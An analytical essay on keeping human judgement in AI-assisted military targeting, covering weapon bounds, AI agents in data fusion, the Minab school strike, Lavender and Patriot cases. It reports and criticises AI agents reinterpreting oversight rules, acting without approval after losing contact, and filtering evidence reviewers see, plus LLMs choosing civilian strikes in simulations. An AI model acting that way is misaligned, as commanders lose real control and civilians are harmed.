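The sensors identify a target type by matching a profile, such as a heat signature, a weight, a speed or an image. A profile for tanks is fairly safe, but one that also fits civilian trucks is dangerous unless something keeps those trucks out of the area. People are the hardest targets to specify, because a soldier can surrender at any moment and gain protection. Boulanin and colleagues therefore expect weapons aimed at people to need closer human supervision or direct human control in all circumstances.

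Limits on area and time reduce the number of things that can change. Forces can control the surroundings by declaring exclusion zones at sea and in the air, or by putting up barriers and warnings on land. The proposal also includes a fail-safe that would make a weapon stop, return or destroy itself if it exceeded its permitted area or time. The proposal adds supervision by a person who can intervene in all but the most static and predictable settings.

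These bounds can partly compensate for one another. If an enemy is likely to jam the radio link, a commander can narrow the target profile and rely more on the fail-safe. The workshop considered fictional weapons on land, at sea and in the air, and found no single combination that suited them all. That is a good reason not to prescribe one time limit for every weapon. Without fixed limits, though, a force could adopt the proposal and set bounds so loose that they exclude almost nothing.

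Suppose an officer receives drone footage at 14:00 that shows no civilians in a square of farmland two kilometres on each side. She immediately launches a loitering munition to search the square for truck-mounted rocket launchers for up to an hour, and has no link to it after launch. At 14:10 shells begin to fall on a village three kilometres east of the square, and families leave on foot along the road that crosses the square. Walking at five kilometres an hour, they reach it at 14:46. Four minutes later a rocket launcher pulls off the road beside them. The munition correctly identifies the launcher and dives at it.

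The launcher is a lawful target, so a check of the software's accuracy would find no mistake. But the expected harm to the families may be excessive, which would make the attack wrong. The officer's approval was reasonable at 14:00 but out of date by 14:46. Because nobody is watching, the change does not become apparent to anyone, and so the duty to call off the attack never arises.

A narrower target profile would not have helped, because the munition found exactly what the officer sent it to find. A 20-minute time limit would have ended the search before the families arrived. Excluding the road and a strip on either side would also have prevented the attack. Soldiers at a roadblock, or a second drone watching the road, would have prevented it too, if the officer had been able to abort the munition.

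The time limit also determines how much the officer has to know. A person can walk five kilometres in an hour, so to be sure that nobody could walk into the square during an hour-long search, she would need to check the square and everything within five kilometres of it. That area is about 120 square kilometres and includes the village. A 20-minute limit shrinks the margin around the square to 1.7 kilometres and the total area to about 26 square kilometres, roughly a fifth as much. Cars would make both areas much larger.

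A munition that stopped searching after 20 minutes would have missed the launcher, which arrived after 50, and the launcher's rockets might then have killed the officer's own soldiers. A commander may reasonably accept more risk to hit a launcher that is about to fire. But she should make that choice herself when she sets the time limit, rather than let the munition search until its battery runs out.

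### AI agents before the approval step

Bounds on a weapon do not help if the person setting them has a false picture of the area. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that AI agents could take over assembling that picture, leaving too little for people to judge. She means agents that combine a large language model with memory and tools, and that plan how to reach a goal, carry out a step, check the result and try again.

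Her main example is data fusion, in which software merges drone video, radar, intercepted messages and other reports into a single account of the battlefield. Older software does this using rules that people wrote or trained into it beforehand. A commander could instead tell an agent in ordinary language that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage. The agent might notice that three cameras had picked up a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes and point to the most likely truck, without anyone having programmed it to look for blue.

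Davidovic traces both the appeal and the danger of such agents to four features. They take initiative, for example by sending another drone to look without asking anyone. They interpret orders and conflicting reports. They break a goal into smaller ones and reorder these when circumstances change. They remember earlier missions and use those memories when assessing new evidence.

With older software, engineers can set a confidence level below which the system must consult a person. An AI agent, by contrast, might proceed at a lower confidence level than usual because its records from an earlier mission show that the shade of trees changed a vehicle's colour. Even if engineers write a rule for when to consult someone, a language model may have to interpret it. A reviewer who approves the resulting target nomination judges only the evidence that the agent has chosen.

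Davidovic proposes, as a minimum test, that human judgement must be part of the explanation of why a force hit one target and not another. She compares the reviewer to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling a suspect was near a murder and that the suspect owns the type of gun the killer used, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor signs the charge, but the officer's omission is the main explanation for the wrongful charge. Davidovic argues that, in the same way, a person's final approval does not satisfy the requirement if an agent has selected the facts.

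She considers whether judgement at other stages could make up for this. Developers exercise judgement when they design and test an agent, but the agent later adapts its plans to circumstances they never saw. People could monitor it during operations, but it would process too much for them to follow, so they would need another AI system to monitor it. They would then be judging the monitor's reports on the agent rather than the evidence about the target.

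Davidovic's prosecutor example supports a narrower conclusion than the one she draws. Human analysts also choose what commanders see, and sometimes leave out the decisive fact. The example depends on the prosecutor having no way to discover the video. A reviewer who could open the original footage and consult a separate source might find what an agent had missed and stop an attack on a building. The reviewer's judgement would then be the main explanation of why the building was not attacked. Davidovic is right that signing a summary does not give a person's judgement this role, but she has not shown that every use of agents in data fusion rules it out.

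It is also unclear how far armed forces have adopted such agents. Davidovic concedes this, and says there is no public evidence that Lattice, the Anduril battle-management software she uses as an example, is built around a language model. But in its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon promises to develop agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Days later, its Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that would let people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

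### Command in place of control

Davidovic considers a ban on these agents unrealistic. She wants governments to stop treating human judgement as the main safeguard where it can do little, test the agents more thoroughly, and limit how far removed a person's judgement may be from the outcome. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, April 2026) takes a more favourable view of machines with initiative. It proposes replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human command", under which a machine chooses how to carry out a commander's intent within set limits. The machine could even divide its mission into parts and delegate them to other machines.

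The model is mission command, the doctrine by which many Western armies tell subordinates what to achieve and let them decide how. The term "meaningful human command" comes from S. K. Devitt, who in 2023 proposed "advance control directives" for weapons, inspired by the instructions patients leave about future medical care. Hepworth and colleagues prefer to build on existing military doctrine. They argue that constant supervision slows a force down and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam. Both are real problems, and a rule that ignored them would be hard to follow in a war like the one in Ukraine.

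Their only worked case is a fictional medical evacuation. A commander has to send an unconscious soldier to hospital in a driverless vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks one that is partly hidden by trees and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a deviation adds more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend a course of action. It slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3%. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour while it is under way and approves it.

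By Davidovic's test, the commander's judgement explains a good deal of this journey, including the choice of a slower and safer route. It does not explain the decision to exceed the limit without an answer from the commander. The order required the vehicle to notify the commander but did not specify whether it then had to wait, and the vehicle's software chose to continue. This is the problem Davidovic identified, because a machine interpreted the rule that was supposed to bring a person back into the decision. Hepworth and colleagues present the software's choice as a success, comparable to what one would expect from a good human subordinate.

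The vehicle's conduct may well have been best for the wounded soldier, but the same conduct would be much more dangerous in an attack. Suppose a munition had a limit on the number of civilians near a rocket launcher, and it lost contact just as it detected more than the limit allowed. It might infer that the commander wanted the launcher destroyed above all, and strike. The commander in the story could still have turned the vehicle round when the message arrived, but could not have undone a strike. Hepworth and colleagues claim that their approach extends to all military AI, including autonomous weapons, but do not test it on a decision to attack. Their vehicle also responds to lost contact by taking more freedom, whereas the fail-safe in the SIPRI and ICRC proposal would make a weapon stop or turn back.

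Mission command also poses a difficulty for Davidovic. A general who orders a battalion to hold a town does not know which houses it will fire at. The general's judgement explains little about any particular shot, but the battalion still fights with human judgement because its lieutenants and sergeants judge for themselves. If machines replace them, only the general's broad instructions remain. Hepworth and colleagues admit that commanders and machines cannot share mutual trust, and that shared understanding between them is an open research problem. That makes it hard to claim that a machine's initiative can replace a lieutenant's judgement.

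Meaningful human command could still meet Davidovic's test for some attacks if the commander set limits that no language model could reinterpret. Davidovic recommends building agents with some parts that a language model does not interpret. A munition could have a fixed search area, a fixed end time and a rule that it must not strike if it loses contact. If it then spared a house outside the area or turned back after 20 minutes, it would do so because of the commander's decision. But the commander would still have to decide where to draw the area, and might do so using a map that an agent had compiled.

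## What the person must know to judge a machine's proposal

A careful reviewer can still misjudge a machine's proposal if her information is outdated or incomplete. Suppose a decision-support system proposes a two-storey building as an enemy headquarters. The reviewer needs to know how often such proposals are wrong in this area, because software that finds headquarters reliably in open country may do badly in a town. She also needs the evidence behind the software's label, such as images or intercepted calls.

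The person judging the proposal needs to know the date of each piece of evidence, because a headquarters may have moved out of the target building last week. They also need to know what the system has no data from, such as the inside of the building, a street no drone has covered, or a database it isn't connected to. To judge proportionality, they need to know who lives, works or studies nearby, and at what hours.

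The person will rarely have all of this information. If she can see what is missing, she can ask for a new image, propose a smaller weapon or reject the proposal. A label without a date or source gives her no basis for questioning it.

### How often nominations are wrong

Suppose an army screens the 100,000 people in a town, of whom 1,000 are combatants, and its software finds 900 of them. The software also wrongly flags 99 of the other 99,000 people, or 0.1%. Reviewers then receive 999 nominations, of which about 10% are wrong. If the software instead wrongly flags 1% of the non-combatants, or 990 people, about 52% of the 1,890 nominations are wrong.

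The two error rates, though they sound small, produce so many wrong nominations because non-combatants outnumber combatants by 99 to 1. The share of nominations that are wrong depends as much on the combatants' share of the population, which statisticians call the base rate, as on the software.

| Combatants among 100,000 people | Others wrongly flagged | Correct nominations | Wrong nominations | Share of nominations that are wrong | Overall accuracy |
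|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 99 | 10% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 990 | 52% | 98.9% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 53% | 99.9% |

Accuracy here means the share of all 100,000 people whom the software classifies correctly. It is a poor guide for a reviewer because nearly all of them are civilians whom the software rightly ignores. In the first town, a program that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate, making it more accurate than the version that wrongly flags 1%.

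The last row of the table shows the better version of the software in a town with only 100 combatants. Its accuracy rises slightly, but more than half of its nominations are now wrong. The same could happen in a single town, with no change to the software, if most of the combatants left. A rough estimate of the number of combatants is useful even though nobody knows the exact number. If the second town had 200 combatants, more than a third of the nominations would still be wrong.

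The reviewer can use these figures to decide how sceptical to be before she looks at the evidence. A second source can then greatly reduce the share of her approvals that are wrong. Suppose drone footage, which the software never used, appears to confirm 90% of the genuine combatants in the 1,890 nominations and 5% of the others. If she approves only the confirmed ones, about 6% of her approvals will be wrong instead of 52%. This improvement depends on the footage being independent of the software's data. If both sources relied on the same phone records, they would tend to be wrong about the same people.

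### The school at Minab

The most serious known case of a wrong target in the Iran war stemmed from an old database entry. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. US forces were attacking an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps facility next door. The most detailed public account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report that draws on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

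Counts of the dead at the Minab school differ. In early April, Minab's prosecutor gave a final figure of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks this down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. Amnesty International also counted 156 dead, including 120 children. Bloomberg put the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. In March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gave a toll of at least 175. Iranian state media reported at least 168 children killed, more than the prosecutor's total for all victims, and 14 teachers, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

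The site had once been military. Satellite images from 2013 showed the school and the base as parts of one compound. By 2016 a fence divided them, and the school had its own entrance. A 2018 image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In December 2025, two months before the strike, dozens of people appeared to be playing in the yard, according to Antena 3's Romanian summary of a CNN report. The American target database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

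In 2019 a US intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Staff reviewed the building again in later years without updating that database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*.

In the weeks before the war, analysts rushed to update thousands of target records but did not finish. They started with mobile targets and the sites they thought most dangerous to US forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft, and left fixed sites for later. As a result, much of the intelligence on the war's first targets was more than ten years old, as Aydogan (2026) reports in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, citing CNN. This order was defensible because a launcher can move overnight, but a building's use can also change while its coordinates stay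 the same.

CNN's sources said the target-development software displayed warnings about records that needed rechecking. A senior officer had to approve any target with such a warning before it could join the strike list. Commanders approved some of these targets anyway to save time, and two of the sources said this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

The Pentagon also had teams that mapped where civilians lived and worked, estimated how many might be present and suggested less dangerous ways to attack. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts reduced the team at Central Command, which carried out the strike, from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, the officials told Bloomberg, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners chose not to involve them. Such a review was routine but not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether it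 would have raised doubts about this site.

### Whether AI had a part in it

Central Command used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 streams of data for commanders. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with other potential targets, with its old classification still uncorrected, and it emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. According to people involved in the investigation, Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. The software therefore had a part in the strike, but the data already contained the error when it reached Maven.

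The officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to point out stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why they expected this. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Even if Palantir is right about its contract, the misunderstanding matters because a reviewer who believes the software has checked a record's age has less reason to check it herself.

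This account is hard to reconcile with CNN's. If the software for developing targets displayed warnings about old records, it is strange that staff were waiting for software to warn them. Perhaps the warnings appeared in a different system, or only the senior officers saw them, but the published accounts do not settle this.

They also leave open whether an AI model ranked the school as a target or Maven only passed it along on a list. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* says that available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack. Nobody has published who approved the target, what that officer saw on the screen, or whether it included a recent image.

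In March, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked Hegseth what role AI had played in identifying the site. The Pentagon had not publicly answered by September, according to Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian summary of the investigation. Officials said that the internal report had been nearly complete for months. In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that it would not be released until at least after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The elections have passed and the report is still not public. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike, and President Trump once suggested that Iran had caused it.

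A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. In November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) began their own legal analysis, based on the available evidence, in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*.

Minab is therefore evidence that an approval can fail when the approver does not check the sources that contain the facts against a target. US intelligence had the 2019 note, and anyone could have bought the satellite images. The case is much weaker evidence that AI mistakes schools for military bases, because the classification was years old and may well have been right when someone first made it. A staff working from paper lists might have made the same mistake, although over several hours someone might also have opened a recent photograph.

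To apply the base-rate calculation to a fixed site like this one, the reviewer needs to know how often records that nobody has checked for ten years are wrong. A figure for Maven as a whole would not show this. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If 99% of the records behind such a list were correct, about ten targets would still be wrong.

### Confidence scores and explanations

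Developers often propose showing reviewers a confidence score beside each nomination. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right, so that about 90 of every 100 nominations marked "90%" are correct. A score calibrated in one place may not be calibrated in another.

Suppose developers test the software from the first town on a group in which half the people are combatants. It flags 90% of the combatants and 1% of the others, so 99% of its flags are correct. The developers program the screen to show "99%" beside each nomination. In the town, where only one person in a hundred is a combatant, only 48% of its flags are correct. The software still flags the same share of each group as it did in the test, but the score misleads the reviewer because the developers calculated it for a population with far more combatants.

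A score can still help reviewers decide which nominations to examine longest, because those with low scores may be wrong more often than those with high ones, even if the percentages are inaccurate. But the score won't reflect errors in data that the software accepts as correct. If a database has long listed a school as a military base, the school could receive a high score and therefore a short review.

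An explanation shows the reviewer how the software reached its output. It might highlight the part of an image that influenced the result most, or list the factors in words. This can expose a bad reason. If the software has labelled a lorry as a rocket launcher and the highlighted area covers a stack of drainpipes, the reviewer can reject the nomination. But an explanation covers only the data the software used. An accurate explanation of the Minab nomination might have been "recorded as a Revolutionary Guard facility", even though the database record was wrong about the building.

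The reviewer would have learned more from the date of the record, the image it was based on and a notice that nobody had checked it since. CNN's sources say the warnings gave roughly this information, at least about age, and commanders overrode them. The warnings may have been too general to change anyone's mind. If much of the target list was more than ten years old, a warning about age probably applied to hundreds of sites and did not indicate that one of them was a school.

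The way a display presents evidence can also affect a reviewer's judgement. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists framing effects among the ways decision-support systems can undermine careful judgement. A framing effect occurs when presenting the same facts differently changes what people choose. An explanation that lists only the reasons for an attack frames the nomination as a case for approval. An army could require the display to show the strongest evidence against the target too, or to state that nobody had looked for any. Whether reviewers would act on that evidence also depends on how readily they defer to the machine.

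### Summaries written by language models

According to Wood and colleagues, companies advertise large language models as a way to turn intelligence into short briefings and to explain other software's findings in plain words. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American defence projects that involve such models, including one from November 2024 that made Anthropic's Claude available on classified networks for uses that include summarising intelligence. A Bloomberg article published by NDTV reported that Anthropic's tools were also used in the Iran operations. The reported causes of the Minab strike do not include a faulty summary.

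A reviewer with 50 pages on a building and a few minutes to read them will miss things, so a summary is attractive. But a summary changes the evidence even when every sentence in it is true. Suppose the file contains three items. In 2013 an analyst identified the building as a military office. A 2015 report repeated this and cited the analyst. In 2019 another analyst wrote, "New fence and playground. Possible school. Recommend review." A language model might condense all this to "Multiple reports identify the site as a military office; some structural changes since 2019."

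Every sentence in that summary is true, but the reviewer would probably approve the strike after reading it. The summary makes two reports based on one observation look like independent confirmation. It omits the dates of the older reports and the recommendation to check, and it changes "possible school" to "structural changes". Language models can also make claims that appear nowhere in the file. A reviewer who opened the documents could catch these fairly easily, but she is less likely to notice an omission.

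Human assistants also leave things out, like the police officer in Davidovic's example, but a careless assistant affects only the files they handle. If a model tended to omit remarks that express doubt, it would omit them from every file it processed, and all the reviewers would miss the same kind of warning.

Drinkall offers some evidence that the choice of model matters, although he tested decisions instead of summaries. He ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose military actions for fictional countries. All three models targeted civilian objects at times. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The models also accepted more civilian deaths as a crisis went on, with the average casualty value attached to their choices rising from 16.5 early in the simulations to 27.7 late.

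These models are now old, and Drinkall used the public versions, not ones adapted for military use, so his results cannot show how often a current model would leave a playground out of a briefing. They do suggest that an army should test a new model before switching to it, because reviewers could otherwise start receiving different advice from the same files without knowing why.

Used differently, a language model could have helped at Minab. Wood and colleagues report that Palantir says users of MetaConstellation, another of its products, can question the system in ordinary language. A reviewer could have asked a model whether anyone had ever recorded a change at the site. With access to the system that held the 2019 note, the model might have found the note in seconds. Without that access, it might have replied that it had found no changes, and the reviewer could have taken this to mean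 that there were none. A safer answer would name the databases the model had searched and link each statement to a dated document that the reviewer could open.

### Checking targets against public maps

Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that the remedy for such errors may be more automation. One of their ideas is to compare each target with public sites such as Google Maps and send any anomaly to a person, NDTV reported. Under the Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine, AI is also expected to corroborate data by comparing several sources, but the doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight.

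The school's case is a good argument against keeping software out of targeting altogether. The school operated openly, and its playground was visible from space. A program that compared old records with recent images could probably have flagged it, and unlike an analyst, it would not have had to leave the fixed sites until last. Palantir has since added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools had already caught some anomalies, but nobody has published how many they caught or missed.

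Such a check would also produce more specific warnings than the ones about age. Suppose a list contains 1,000 fixed sites, ten of which are wrong, and a map check catches nine of the ten but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50. Analysts then have about 59 alerts to investigate. Most are false, but examining 59 sites closely is far more manageable than examining 1,000. An alert that a map shows a school at the site also gives the analyst a definite claim to check, which a warning that the record is old does not.

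If a check against public maps caught nine of ten wrong sites, the tenth would still pass without an alert. Public maps are incomplete in many war zones, and they rarely show that a family has moved into an empty warehouse. An enemy could also label an arms depot as a clinic, which is a good reason to have a person review conflicts between the map and the proposal instead of cancelling the attack automatically. If the machine nominated a person rather than a building, a map would show little about who that person is.

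The most serious risk is that staff would treat the absence of an alert as proof that a site was military. Some people at Central Command already believed that Maven was performing a check that Palantir says it was never meant to do. A reviewer would need to see which maps and images the program had compared, how old they were, and whether it had found a military site or found nothing.

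## Whether there is time to decide and power to refuse

The eight reviewers in the invented example work ten hours each, so together they have 4,800 minutes a day, an average of 12 minutes for each of the 400 nominations. In that time a reviewer can open the images, read the dates on the evidence and perhaps consult one other source. If the software starts nominating 4,000 targets a day and the army adds no staff, the average falls to 72 seconds, barely enough to read the screen.

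Suppose a proper check takes 30 minutes, because the reviewer has to find a recent image and ask an analyst about it. The cell can then properly check 160 nominations a day. The table shows what happens if the reviewers check 160 chosen at random and approve the rest unread. It assumes that 10% of nominations are wrong and that a proper check always reveals the mistake.

| Nominations a day | Time for each if shared equally | Properly checked | Wrong | Wrong and caught | Wrong but approved |
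|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 30 minutes | 160 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 400 | 12 minutes | 160 | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| 4,000 | 72 seconds | 160 | 400 | 16 | 384 |

The reviewers work equally hard and catch 16 mistakes in all three cases, but their catch rate falls from 100% to 40% and then to 4%. Checking all 4,000 nominations properly would take 200 reviewers. In practice, reviewers would probably glance at every nomination instead of leaving most of them unread. They would catch some obvious mistakes, such as a target marked in the middle of a lake, and miss those that take half an hour to find.

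Directive 3000.09 sets no minimum review time and no maximum number of nominations per reviewer. An army under such a rule can make its human judgement requirement meaningless by sending reviewers too many nominations, without changing the rule or telling anyone to be careless. A minimum of 30 minutes per nomination would prevent this, because the cell could then approve no more than 160 targets a day, however many the software proposed.

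### The claim of 20 seconds in Gaza

The best-known claim about real review times concerns Lavender, an AI-based system that reportedly marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants whom the Israeli army might kill. In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, Abraham (2024) reported that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the system's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said that people were often only a "rubber stamp" and described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, to check that the target was male.

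At that pace, one person could review all 400 nominations in the invented example in less than two and a quarter hours. But what the officer checked matters at least as much as how long the check took. Checking that the target is male catches a mistake only if the machine has marked a woman or a girl. A man whom Lavender had confused with a fighter of the same name would pass this check whether the officer took 20 seconds or 20 minutes.

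All this evidence is testimony. The Conversation notes that the report rests on six unnamed sources in Israeli intelligence, and that a parallel report in the Guardian drew on the same people and so does not independently confirm it. Abraham's article attributes the 20 seconds to one source, while a later article in +972 Magazine attributes it to "intelligence officers" in the plural, so it is unclear how common the practice was. Nobody has published a log of how long the reviews took.

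The Israeli military denied the account. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and that Lavender is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It added that analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and in the army's own orders. This contradicts Abraham's sources on what the rules required, but not on how long the checks took. An army can require an independent examination without setting a minimum time, and an officer in a hurry might count a 20-second check as one.

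The army became willing to kill a wider range of people, and this may have shortened the reviews more than the software did. Fortune (2024), summarising the investigation, reports that Israel had previously allowed such assassinations only after a thorough assessment found that the target was a senior Hamas operative. There are few senior operatives, so staff could study each one. If an army extends the category to 30,000 people, the cell in the example would need more than six months to spend half an hour checking each one.

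+972 Magazine argues that generating targets quickly creates a need to authorise them quickly. That need arises only if the army intends to attack most of the targets the machine generates. It could instead have treated the list as leads, investigated as many as its staff could handle and left the rest alone.

### The pace of the war in Iran

The official record of the 2026 American campaign in Iran gives the number of targets struck but no review times. US Central Command reissued its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) as the war went on, counting about 6,000 targets in the first 13 days, more than 11,000 after 29 days and more than 13,000 by 6 April. Over those 38 days US forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day, somewhat fewer than the 400 nominations in the example. The pace was highest at the start, with more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours.

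Reviewers had more time than the 86 seconds per target that comes from dividing 24 hours by 1,000 targets, because many people could work at once and they started before the morning of the attack. The U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* reports that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the opening strikes as the culmination of months and sometimes years of deliberate planning. The armed forces therefore had time to check fixed sites, although the outdated record behind the Minab strike shows that they did not always use it.

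There was probably less time to decide on targets that appeared during the war. Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026) reports Caine's figure of 4,000 "dynamic" targets (those that forces find and attack as an operation unfolds), or roughly 100 a day. In LatestLY's account of the same briefing, rapid command systems "immediately addressed" these targets, which could mean within two minutes or two hours. Some were mobile missile launchers, which are easy to recognise as military, but it takes longer to find out who is standing near them.

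In a video quoted in Democracy Now!'s *Speeding Up the “Kill Chain”*, Admiral Cooper of US Central Command said that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and that AI can cut processes that took hours or days to seconds. Both claims could be true, because sifting data faster does not in itself shorten the human review that follows, but Cooper did not say how long that review lasts.

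*The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) quotes a video in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, described the work that Maven saves. He said that staff previously worked in eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand. Few people would want to return to that, but each transfer gave someone a chance to notice a mistake. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that the present approach was to "sprint as fast as we can with scissors".

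In their letter to Hegseth about Minab, House Democrats also sought the missing information, asking whether people review AI output "and at what point" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*, 2026). *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported in September on how widely the software has spread, but the number of users does not show how many of them review targets or how many nominations each reviewer handles in a shift.

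On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body, held a hearing on military AI. The hearing page, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, none of them a serving official. They included researchers from the Carnegie Endowment and the University of Massachusetts Boston and advocates from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The testimony covered the act of pressing an approval button, one person supervising several systems, and decisions that once took hours and now take minutes.

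These are plausible accounts of how a review can fail, and the arithmetic for the invented cell supports them. They are weaker evidence about what happened in Iran, because no witness spoke for the staff who approved the strikes. The public record contains official totals but no review times for Iran, and a disputed review time from unnamed sources for Gaza.

### Vetoes over supervised weapons

The operator of a supervised weapon can only veto an attack, so if she runs out of time, the attack goes ahead. The veto window runs from when the weapon shows what it is about to attack until the last moment the operator can stop it. In that time she has to notice the alert, understand it, check it against other information and send the command to stop the attack.

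Suppose a ship's defensive system detects an object 15 kilometres away, flying towards the ship at 300 metres a second, and has to fire by the time the object is three kilometres away. The operator has 40 seconds to intervene. If she needs five seconds to notice the alert, 25 to look through a list of friendly flights and five to press the button, she has just enough time to stop an attack on a friendly jet. If the object flies low and the radar first detects it at six kilometres, she has ten seconds, and can use her veto only if she already knew that a friendly jet was due.

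Operators also have less time for each decision when they oversee many machines. Suppose an operator oversees ten loitering munitions, each of which finds a possible target every five minutes and strikes after 30 seconds unless she objects. She needs 20 seconds to assess each alert. On average she gets two alerts a minute, which take 40 seconds to assess, so she has enough time overall. But munitions that reach an enemy position together will send their alerts together. If three alerts arrive at once, she finishes assessing the second after 40 seconds, ten seconds after the second and third munitions have struck. With 20 munitions, she would need 80 seconds to assess each minute's alerts and could not keep up even if they were evenly spaced.

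Giving operators more time to decide would help them more than a clearer screen. An army could make the munitions wait for approval, but a target may escape in the meantime. It could also assign each operator fewer munitions, but it would then lose the staff savings that made the munitions attractive.

A veto also depends on a working radio link. If the weapon is set to continue its attack when the link fails, an enemy can remove the operator's veto by jamming it. If the weapon is set to hold fire, jamming protects the enemy's troops as well as any civilians nearby. Commanders therefore have a strong reason to choose the first setting in a war with heavy jamming, where operators are also most likely to lose contact.

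### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. Its computer classifies the objects its radar detects, and its launchers fire missiles at those that appear hostile. Late on 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

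The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, reports that the symbol on the battery's screen showed a missile coming directly at the crew. Their equipment sent the aircraft an automatic request to identify itself as friendly and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, and they launched a missile in what they took to be self-defence. A person therefore made the final decision, as many human judgement requirements demand.

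The inquiry found that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats, but not the threats specific to Iraq or how to recognise false alarms.

The crew also had few ways to check what the aircraft was in the minute they had. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. Nobody had loaded a set of identification codes that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's own identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because it was based on the many types available worldwide instead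 of the known threat from Iraq. The inquiry thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the battery's crew more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly.

Later in the campaign, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two (18%) were against friendly aircraft.

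The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, compared those mistakes with some 41,000 coalition flights, which works out to about one wrongful shooting for every 20,000 flights. Although such errors were very rare, they made up a large share of the attacks because there were only nine enemy missiles to engage. This is the same base-rate problem that a reviewer faces when identifying combatants in a town with few of them.

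The board described the operating protocol as "largely automatic" and poorly suited to that war, although it accepted that heavy missile attacks would need such a design. It found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, and recommended more operator involvement and control. That would require changing the software, displays and training as well as the rules.

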